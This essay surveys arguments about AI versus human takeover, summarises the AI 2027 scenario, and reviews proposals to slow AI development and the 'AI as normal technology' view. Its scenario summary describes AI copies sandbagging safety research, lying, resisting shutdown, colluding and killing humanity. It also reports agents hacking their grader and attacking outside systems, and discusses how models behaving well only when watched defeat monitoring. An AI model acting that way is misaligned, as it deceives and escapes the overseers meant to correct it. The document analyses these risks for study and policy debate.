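The best argument that an AI takeover would be worse is that it is more likely to cause extinction. In the comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader points out that hardly anyone wants humanity to die out, while an AI with unpredictable goals might well cause it. People mostly want things from other people, whether love or fear, so a dictator would have reason to keep some of them alive, and a bad regime may still end as long as people survive.

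Another commenter answers that past tyrants needed other people's cooperation, so we can't tell from history what a tyrant who didn't need it would do. A ruler who found AI companions more agreeable than people might replace nearly everyone. That is possible, but it requires an unusual ruler, whereas many different AI goals could lead to extinction.

Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover, though he has considerable doubt. He concedes that developers may train AI mostly on automated tasks that reward productivity instead of kindness, and that such an AI might fill the future with things of little value. The evidence of reward seeking in o3 makes that concession seem more important than it did in early 2025. If a catastrophe must be permanent to be existential, the extinction argument seems stronger, but it does not show that human takeover would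 be tolerable, since the Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years without advanced AI.

### One project or several

The answer matters for policy because some remedies reduce the risk of one kind of takeover but increase the risk of the other. The clearest case is a proposal to merge the West's leading AI projects into one. Competition gives companies a reason to neglect safety, and a single project would have no Western rival to beat. *AI centralization and the one ring* is a deliberately one-sided warning against such a project, but it acknowledges that separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

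Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) describes the drawbacks of a single project. It would have no competitors with the expertise to expose a hidden loyalty in its systems, and no commercial reason to sell its best systems to others. It would also work more closely with the US government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. Designers could add checks and balances, but the project could later drop any that were only policy, whereas a company that has to compete cannot simply decide to stop.

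The safety gains from a merger are uncertain. Regulation could restrain a race between companies without merging them, and competition sometimes encourages firms to build safer products or scrutinise one another's. China might respond to a merger by speeding up its own work. A single project would probably be harder to steal from, since a thief can now choose the company with the weakest security, but it would also be a more tempting target. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power.

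People who agree on the probabilities of AI and human takeover can still disagree about whether to merge several AI projects into one, because they may disagree about how bad each kind of takeover would be. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of AI takeover and a 3% chance of human takeover with several projects, and an 8% chance of AI takeover and a 6% chance of human takeover with one. If the two outcomes are equally bad, keeping several projects is better, because the total risk is 13% rather than 14%. If AI takeover is twice as bad, merging is better, because the weighted total is 22 rather than 23.

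Forethought's researchers have also considered a compromise, an international project modeled on Intelsat, through which many countries jointly ran communications satellites. Forethought describes this as treating AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon, with rules on membership and voting that might make a US-led coalition workable. Shared voting would make it harder for one head of state to take control of the project, but the members would still need a way to enforce votes once the project's AI was more powerful than they were.

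## Rivalry and loss of control together: AI 2027 and the call to slow down

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario of how advanced AI might go wrong, describes month by month how a race with China leads an American company to rely on an AI system that its own researchers suspect of working against them. The scenario includes both a merger of America's AI projects and a small committee in charge of what they build. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and his four co-authors include Scott Alexander, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

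AI 2027 splits into two endings, and its authors recommend neither. When it came out in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, though their median dates were somewhat later.

### From the race to automated research

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain wants to beat both China and its American competitors, so it concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and in mid-2026 it begins to merge its companies' research. In February 2027, China steals OpenBrain's model, Agent-2. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks that achieve little, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

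From then on, AI does more and more of the research. In March 2027 OpenBrain has 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which programs better than any human, but this makes research on algorithms only four times as fast because other parts of the work slow it down. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are making a year's progress every week.

Agent-4 has goals that nobody intended. It is trained mostly to succeed at difficult tasks, and its developers can check its honesty only in a narrow range of cases, so it learns to look honest in the rest. Kokotajlo and colleagues give it a jumble of drives, such as continuing its research and gaining influence, rather than a single aim. An individual copy does not mind being shut down, but the copies as a group try to preserve themselves. Amodei's complaint that pessimists assume a single-minded machine therefore does not apply to this scenario, at least until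 Agent-4 designs a successor whose only purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

Agent-4 then gets better at some alignment research when staff add random noise to it, as if it had been doing the work badly on purpose. Tools that read its internal activity also keep finding thoughts about deception and takeover. The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. After someone leaks the team's memo to the press, the government sets up a joint committee with the company to decide whether to go back.

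### One vote and two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Engineers make quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave the problem. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins the government's trust by promising victory over China. Frightened Chinese leaders offer large concessions for a pause, but the president refuses because America is winning. Both armies then let their AI systems run more and more of their weapons.

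In 2029 the two countries sign a peace treaty and replace their AIs with a successor that the two AIs designed together. The treaty is really a bargain between the AIs, which did not want to fight each other. Goldstein worried that humans and AIs could not make binding agreements as the balance of power shifted. These AIs make their agreement binding by building a successor that will enforce it. People live in luxury until mid-2030, when they get in the way of the successor's factories and it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

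In the slowdown ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. The staff cut off the shared memory of Agent-4's copies, bring in outside researchers and question the copies in isolation. The copies tell contradictory lies, which convinces the company to shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain then builds a weaker model that has to reason in readable English. This model is also misaligned, but researchers can see how, and they use what they learn to train a better model.

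The delay uses up OpenBrain's lead. To restore it, the president makes the other leading American companies sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. The race resumes, and the United States ends up with an obedient superintelligence. China's superintelligence is misaligned and secretly betrays the Chinese government in exchange for a share of the resources in space.

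This ending of *AI 2027* is only partly happy. A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the AI, and a few of them have fantasised about taking over the world. Most people have plenty of money but little influence. Humanity avoids losing control to AI, but it then depends on the restraint of the kind of group that Davidson and colleagues fear.

### Which steps depend on a rival

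| Step | Part that rivalry plays | Part that misaligned goals play |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain automates its research | A main motive, along with competition from American firms | None |
| Agent-4 acquires unintended goals | Haste, which leaves less time for safety work | This step is the misalignment itself |
| The committee keeps using Agent-4 | The fear of losing a two-month lead | They make the decision fatal |
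| Armies hand over to AI | Fear of the other side's weapons | Both countries' AIs encourage the fear |
| Humanity dies | None, since the rival AIs cooperate | They supply the motive |

If OpenBrain had no rival, it could have gone back to Agent-3 and lost little except time and some revenue. Had Agent-4 been obedient, the race might still have ended in war or American domination, but extinction would have been much less likely. The committee has to weigh both dangers when it votes. In the two-state race game described earlier, a government that believes the risk of losing control is high has good reason to hold back if its rival will too. The committee cannot agree on how high that risk is, and it does not expect China to wait.

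OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are mild evidence that a real company might choose to slow down, although both were short and no foreign rival was known to be two months behind in building a superhuman AI researcher.

Critics attacked the scenario's dates first. A physicist who writes as titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that the forecast relied on a curve with little evidence behind it. The curve tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and in one version each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

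T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

With T at four months, the curve reaches infinity after 40 months, whether AI starts with tasks that take a minute or a day. In July 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their median forecast a year and a half later.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected more to the race ending. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argued that it lets one AI become enormously powerful while everybody else's defences hardly improve. If robots can cover the plains with factories by 2030, somebody can also fit buildings with air filters and germ sensors. This is a good objection to how easily the final attack succeeds, but the defenders would need capable AI that was not on the attacker's side, and both superintelligences in the race ending are on that side.

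The scenario also assumes that AI will stop thinking in words that people can read. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that if the first AIs to automate research still reason in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will be more hopeful.

### A forecast that moved back towards 2027

At first, progress was slower than the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. Their forecast dates then moved earlier, with Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers going from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further change.

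The November update changed the forecasts much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. In November, the group also put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

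Their main reason is the METR estimate mentioned earlier, that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. If AI supplies 80% of that doubling on a logarithmic scale, it multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. In the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4%. The speed-up puts this part of the story five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

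The earlier grading covered many kinds of progress, while the new figure covers only how much AI speeds up AI research, so a scenario can be too fast on most measures and too slow on this one. The new figure is also uncertain. METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times, which by the same calculation puts AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4. Simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 if it has to match the 1.7 figure, and a later date if it also has to match the slower pace of last May.

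Most of this evidence comes from one company, and it supports only the middle of the scenario's causal chain. Faster research makes it more likely that people will soon face a decision like the committee's, but not that the AI in question will have Agent-4's goals.

Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, again because of both dangers. They think companies are not on track to align an automated researcher, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training one. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July the group had already proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. Spreading power would also help to avoid the all-powerful committee in the slowdown ending. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) say Kokotajlo aims to replace the race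 with roughly a decade of slower, transparent development.

### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

Amodei long thought that a pause would achieve little. He writes that pausing with the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind in September, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons.

One is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The other is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In his account, the agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the grader that scored them. This behavior is uncomfortably close to that of Agent-4, whose copies also care more about the group than about themselves. The attack did little damage, but Amodei worries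 that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposes that companies slow the growth of their models' capabilities without halting it, and use the time to study the models they have. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

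1. Companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

### How much time a lead can buy

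Amodei does not want democracies to slow down so much that China overtakes them. He thinks projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid. Even if those projects avoided an alignment failure, he expects they could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Anthropic makes a similar case for democratic leadership. It describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial but says Chinese laboratories' models are not far behind in intelligence.

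Some critics argue that China's domestic politics are not enough to establish that it is a threat abroad. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* points out that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from their government's use of AI for repression. That is a reason to fear the government's power at home, but it does not show that the government means to dominate other countries.

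Amodei's condition also limits how much a slowdown can achieve. Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. If American companies are eight months ahead and their Chinese rivals keep up their present speed, the Americans can spend eight extra months on safety, but only once, because doing so uses up their lead. OpenBrain spends its lead this way in the slowdown ending. Amodei wants a year or two, so his plan needs either a longer lead or an agreement with China.

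Bauschard would keep export controls on chips while the United States seeks coordination on safety. These two aims partly conflict. He warns that a large American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act, and cites an analysis suggesting that Beijing might move against Taiwan or American AI projects before the lead became permanent.

### Five principles and a speed limit

At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation on the most advanced AI:

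- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without people
- pacing the frontier as a whole

He still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

The speed limit is the most novel of the five. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

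A waiting period limits how many generations a company can produce in a year, however fast the AI works. A 14-day wait allows at most 26, which would hardly constrain anybody today, while a 90-day wait allows four. The rule does not limit how much each generation can improve on the last, so a company could respond by making larger improvements less often. But evaluators would at least get a fixed period to examine each model before it shaped its successor.

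### Who would control a decisive AI?

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He mainly objects that Amodei describes AI in two incompatible ways. When Amodei writes about safety, he says AI may escape human control, but when he writes about China, he treats it as serving whichever state built it. Bauschard asks why we should assume that Americans will still control AI if it becomes strong enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant to world power.

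Amodei can reply that he does not know which of these will happen and has to prepare for both. If developers solve alignment, it matters a great deal which government controls the AI. If they do not, a careful leader is less likely to lose control of it first than a careless one. There may also be a period when AI can design and fly superior drones but cannot yet outwit its owners, and a lead would then have ordinary military value.

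The reply is more convincing for a moderate lead, such as one that prevents China from defeating American defences, than for an overwhelming advantage that would let one country dictate to the rest. Overcoming a nuclear power's arsenal would probably take AI far more advanced than present systems, and people have the least reason to trust AI that advanced to obey them. A government that wants a lead for safety's sake should therefore be able to say which capabilities it needs to be ahead in, and by how much. Bauschard asks Amodei the same questions.

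### Who should set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but does not want AI companies to regulate themselves. He thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they became inconvenient. He is especially doubtful about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires those supervisors and can impose large fines.

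Pay makes the problem worse. If the evaluators earn as much as Anthropic's engineers, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company, and if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf expects the evaluators' relationship with Anthropic to resemble Arthur Andersen's with Enron, in which the auditor failed to stop Enron's fraud.

Part 2, published eleven weeks after the first essay, partly answers this objection because it asks for laws that would also bind Anthropic. Amodei had already called on governments in September to require evaluators at other companies. Voluntary evaluators can also start work while legislators are still debating, and they may learn what a law should cover. Without them, the public would have to rely on the companies' own accounts in the meantime.

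But Karpf's worry about who writes the rules remains. Anthropic's waiting period is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants in law. If only one company waited 90 days, it would fall behind its rivals. This is a good argument for a law, and it shows how far competition limits what a company will do voluntarily. Governments could adopt the five principles and still give an independent agency the power to choose and pay the evaluators and to stop a training run.

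### What the United States and China have agreed

Governments combine the two framings much as Amodei does. When Trump and Xi met in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House also said that the two leaders would call the technology "super intelligence". Such a channel helps with both dangers because one country can use it to warn the other about an escaped AI or to explain that a cyberattack was an accident. The White House described the channel in a fact sheet, which is one government's account and not a treaty.

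In the week the two leaders met again, in Shenzhen on 19 November, both governments treated AI as a shared danger and as something to compete for. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails, and that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

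The most specific commitment came from a CNBC interview on 20 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. The United States, China and Russia did issue a joint declaration in Shenzhen, but EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) found no new agreement on advanced technology.

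Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target or that an officer approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute. The race ending of *AI 2027* shows why the difference matters, because Agent-5 still needs people's permission for high-level decisions well into 2028, but they almost always take its advice. Requiring human approval for an attack would slow a crisis down, which helps prevent accidental war, but it would do little about an AI that had already won the human's trust.

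Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

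Most of these aims address loss of control, but the choice of the G20 also addresses rivalry, since the United States and China are both members and neither would have to slow down alone. So far the compact is only a British proposal. Burnham will have to persuade Trump that it differs from the global regulation he rejected in Shenzhen. The parts that would do most to reassure China, such as independent checks on American companies, may be the hardest for Washington to accept.

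## The view that AI is a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that very capable AI will soon become powerful enough to escape human control. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. Both technologies transformed society, but Narayanan and Kapoor call them "normal" because they spread gradually and institutions shaped their effects.

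The view that AI is a normal technology combines a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a recommendation to treat it as a tool that people can and should control. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise both utopians and pessimists for treating AI as something like a separate species, a comparison Ngo makes in his "second species" argument. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep most of the power, and they expect AI's harms, such as inequality, to resemble those of earlier technologies.

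They present this as the median outcome and do not attach probabilities to it. They also decline to look much further ahead, arguing that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

### From a new model to a changed society

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four steps that people often conflate. Invention is developing new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation is developing products that use them. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of its use through society. In law, for example, a laboratory trains a model, another company turns it into a tool for finding precedents, and a law firm buys the tool. Perhaps much later, firms change how they train junior lawyers and courts change what they accept.

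Each step takes time, and the last ones take longest. In a talk on the essay at a World Bank conference, Narayanan used the example of factory electrification. Owners who just replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they rebuilt their factories around small motors on individual machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades for the same reason. Some obstacles may last even longer. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

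A standard formula from computing shows why a much better tool can make so little difference. If AI makes a share *s* of a process *k* times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new drug takes three years to discover and seven years to test. If AI made discovery ten times faster, the total would fall from 10 years to 7.3, making the whole process about 1.4 times faster. Even if discovery were instant, testing would still take seven years.

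Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI's effects would be slow even if capabilities advanced rapidly. So *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published in September 2025, says that disappointing models should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, and that breakthroughs should not make anyone less so. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore does not refute their essay, but it makes one of its examples look dated. The example was that GPT-4 had reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which revealed little about whether it could practise law. Models now do far more than recall memorised material, though METR's trial of evaluations designed by models suggests that the gap between performance on tests and performance at work has not closed.

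### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that intelligence is a poor guide to it. People today have far more power than their distant ancestors, mostly because of better tools rather than better brains. In their view, AI is another such tool, so it should be compared with people who use AI. This directly answers Russell's gorilla analogy, since gorillas could never use human intelligence for their own purposes.

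*Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the essay, traces the disagreement to the link between an AI system's capability and its power. People who fear superintelligence expect a more capable system to become more powerful almost automatically, so they concentrate on keeping control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor want institutions to intervene earlier, when people decide how much power to give the system. Stockfish, for example, can beat every human at chess but has no power, because nobody has connected it to anything important.

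The distinction between capability and power is useful, but some capabilities give an AI system power without anyone's permission. Hacking is the obvious example, since OpenAI did not decide to give its agents access to Hugging Face's systems, or its research model access to the internet. Persuasion could work similarly, as in Christiano's account of a takeover, where an AI system recruits human allies.

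Narayanan and Kapoor think few practical tasks leave AI as much room to surpass human ability as chess does. In particular, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to make humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the *guide* that their claim about forecasting rests on the large element of chance involved, not on biology. A trained team with simple software may already be close to the best anyone can do with the available data.

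These predictions are welcome because much else in the theory is hard to test. The prediction about persuasion is narrower than it looks, though. An AI that won more arguments than professional campaigners would refute it only if the listeners then acted against their own interests. An AI seeking allies might not need to make people do that, because it could offer them something they wanted.

### Controlling AI without aligning it

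Most people who fear a loss of control think safety depends on giving AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers and users can control AI without solving that problem, and in the *guide* they say that doing so does not seem particularly hard. Their methods include audits, monitoring, fail-safes and "least privilege", the rule in computer security that a program gets only the access it needs. They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of such work.

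A company that uses an AI to pay its bills can limit it to approved suppliers and payments under £500, and have separate software freeze the account if the pattern of payments changes. None of these measures depends on the AI's goals. Narayanan and Kapoor do not propose that a person approve every action, because the person would end up approving actions without checking them, or the company would lose business to a less careful rival.

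*AI as Normal Technology* also cautions against relying on a model to refuse harmful requests, because a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or to victims of fraud. Email filters and banks' fraud checks can stop the fraud whoever wrote the message. In response to the thought experiment in which an AI destroys the world to make paperclips, the essay argues that a system that took instructions so literally would fail at ordinary work, so nobody would put it in charge of anything important.

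That answer works against a machine too stupid to understand what people want, but much less well against one that understands exactly and behaves accordingly while they are checking. The version of o3 that sided with its grader understood its instructions, and Claude Mythos 5.2 often suspects it is being tested. A company that gives AI systems more responsibility based on their record may learn mainly how they behave when they expect to be checked.

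OpenAI's troubles in 2026 are the best available test of the claim that control is ordinary engineering, and they only partly support it. The remedies, such as wider monitoring, were fairly ordinary, but the company adopted them only after its earlier safeguards had failed. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to the essay, argues that controlling advanced AI will take technical breakthroughs. The events of 2026 do not establish that, because the models were fairly easy to stop in the end. But one of the world's most experienced AI companies got the basics wrong, which makes it look too optimistic to call control "not particularly hard".

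### Resilience instead of restriction

Governments could try to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous models away from most people, a policy called nonproliferation. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They defend this choice most fully in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their account of AI's slow economic effects but is more alarmed by the risks.

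Nuclear nonproliferation works as well as it does because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent for AI. The basic techniques are public, and they estimate that models anyone can download or rent are at most a few months behind the best. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, a government would have to license new models, restrict downloadable ones, and keep adding controls as the technology advanced. A single discovery that made training cheaper could then defeat the whole system, and society would not have prepared its defences.

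The main precedent for this view is computer security. When malicious programs called worms began to spread through networks, companies improved their software and paid people to report its flaws, and nobody responded by restricting access to the internet. Programs that find vulnerabilities automatically have been better than unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them, but defenders use them too and know their own systems better than an intruder does. The American government did try to restrict encryption software, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. It later gave up most of those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

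To guard against biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan would strengthen defenses at the later steps an attacker still has to complete. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders more carefully, governments could track dangerous materials, and trusted experts could test the defenses for gaps by trying to produce a dangerous compound with AI's help.

Suppose a new capability would let criminals do 10 units of damage a month. A restriction that keeps it from them for six months prevents 60 units in total. Defences that halve the damage prevent 5 units a month, so they match that total after a year and continue to help. The two policies also work well together, because defenders can use the six months to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in part, saying that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

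A short delay matters more if a single attack could kill millions of people, because society cannot learn from a series of such attacks. Even then, the delay helps most if society uses it to build defences. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner shares the worry that AI could enable attacks on this scale, but she thinks a strict nonproliferation regime would fail to stop them and would damage people's freedom.

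Resilience also suits people who fear a human takeover, since restricting advanced AI to a few approved developers would give more power to those developers and the officials who approve them. It offers little to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect no defence to hold against a superintelligence. It also requires a lot of governments, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at passing laws, funding programmes and coordinating agencies, which is one reason orders to a few AI companies look so tempting.

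### The restatement of November 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan have since started a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) chart responses to AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing down the technology as the main way to keep people safe. Other people take the obstacles seriously but want to protect existing professions and institutions from change. The three want to take both the potential and the obstacles seriously.

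Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where one side predicts that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly every disease and the other replies that clinical trials take years. They agree that trials are slow but ask whether regulators and researchers could speed them up, for instance by replacing some tests with computer simulations. In the earlier drug example, halving the seven years of testing would save 3.5 years, more than instant discovery would.

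Kapoor and colleagues have kept the core of the 2025 theory. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has its effects, and they still want policy to centre on resilience, with alignment as one defence among many. They also call AI transformative, but this is less of a concession than it sounds because the original essay had already compared AI with electricity.

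They have changed their emphasis in two respects. The essay argued that keeping control of AI required no drastic policies, while the restatement calls for "dramatic institutional change". These positions are compatible, since the essay rejected drastic restrictions on AI and the restatement proposes reforms to everything around it, but the second is much less reassuring. The larger change concerns recursive self-improvement. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discussed it. Their *guide* said that AI developers were nowhere close to it and that it would not lead to superintelligence anyway, though they conceded in a footnote that their theory was more likely to be wrong if it happened. Kapoor and colleagues now treat measuring progress towards it as a research priority, and hope to get early warning of its effects.

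### Companies that adopt their own inventions

The prediction of a long delay between invention and adoption depends on inventors and adopters being different people. An AI company that uses its own models for research is inventor, product designer and customer at once. It needs no regulator's approval, and its staff know the technology better than anyone. In the formula above, AI that works ten times faster speeds up drug development by a factor of only about 1.4 because it helps with 30% of the process. If it helped with 90% of AI research, it would speed up that research by a factor of 5.3.

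The figures from Anthropic and METR described earlier suggest that this was happening to a considerable extent by late 2026. Describing self-improvement as "nowhere close" was defensible in 2025 but no longer is.

Kapoor and colleagues reply that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents conduct open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If AI cannot choose good questions or recognise a promising result, people will remain a bottleneck however fast it writes code. This is evidence that a fully automated AI laboratory is not imminent, but a new generation of models could overturn it within months.

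Their other reply, from the *guide*, would still hold if such models were built. Many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, in factories, laws and people's habits, and a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. This is a strong argument about cures and economic growth, but a weaker one about danger because, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say, an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. The same is true of an AI system that has escaped its operators, and the hostile swarm that Amodei fears would not need hospitals and law firms to have changed how they work.

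### Fast adoption and slow loss

Elsewhere in the economy, the two sides disagree even about how fast people are adopting AI now. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* argues that the pursuit of profit and the race between the United States and China will remove many of the obstacles to adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the *guide* that people confuse having access to AI with using it. A widely shared chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, but ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after the release of the first models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. Most American doctors reported using AI, but many meant tasks like transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% between 2023 and 2024.

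These figures are too old to settle much about systems that can work unattended for days. But the distinction between access and use still holds, and it helps explain why total employment kept growing while models improved so much. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that instant access has probably sped up diffusion slightly. They predicted a process lasting decades, so twenty months of data from the wider economy could hardly refute them.

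But gradual disempowerment could take decades and still end badly. The slow spread of AI might even help it, because there would be no single moment at which to object. One reader notes in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* that Narayanan himself has described a future in which chief executives could leave most or all of a company's big decisions to AI. The executives would still be formally in charge, much like the president in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

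Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that every stage between a new model and a changed society gives people a chance to influence the outcome. In the *guide*, they present these "points of leverage" as the main reason to worry less about the speed of development. For example, a profession can refuse to let AI sign off on a diagnosis, and a legislature can make companies liable for what their systems do. Kulveit and colleagues would welcome such rules, but they doubt that people will keep using this leverage once competitors gain by giving it up. Narayanan and Kapoor make almost the same point when they predict that companies that have a human approve every decision will lose to less careful rivals. They think better methods of oversight will solve that problem. But each company and government would still decide which choices to leave to people, so people could end up making the important ones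 or only checking that the machines ran smoothly.

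## How experts divide: five surveys from 2021 to 2026

The share of experts who hold each of these views depends on who counts as an expert and how the question is worded. Narayanan and Kapoor would find plenty of support among people who write papers on machine learning, but much less among people who work on AI safety. Five surveys give some idea of these shares, though only the oldest asked directly which danger would be to blame for a catastrophe.

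### Which scenario would be to blame?

In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide 100% probability among the possible explanations. Of the 135 people they wrote to, 75 answered, a far higher response rate than in later surveys of AI researchers.

They offered five scenarios and an "other" option. One was a takeover by a superintelligence, and two were the kinds of failure that Christiano described in 2019. The remaining two were a war that AI makes worse and deliberate misuse of AI. The median answers for the five were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. (Medians need not add up to 100%, because a few very high answers raise an average without moving the median much.)

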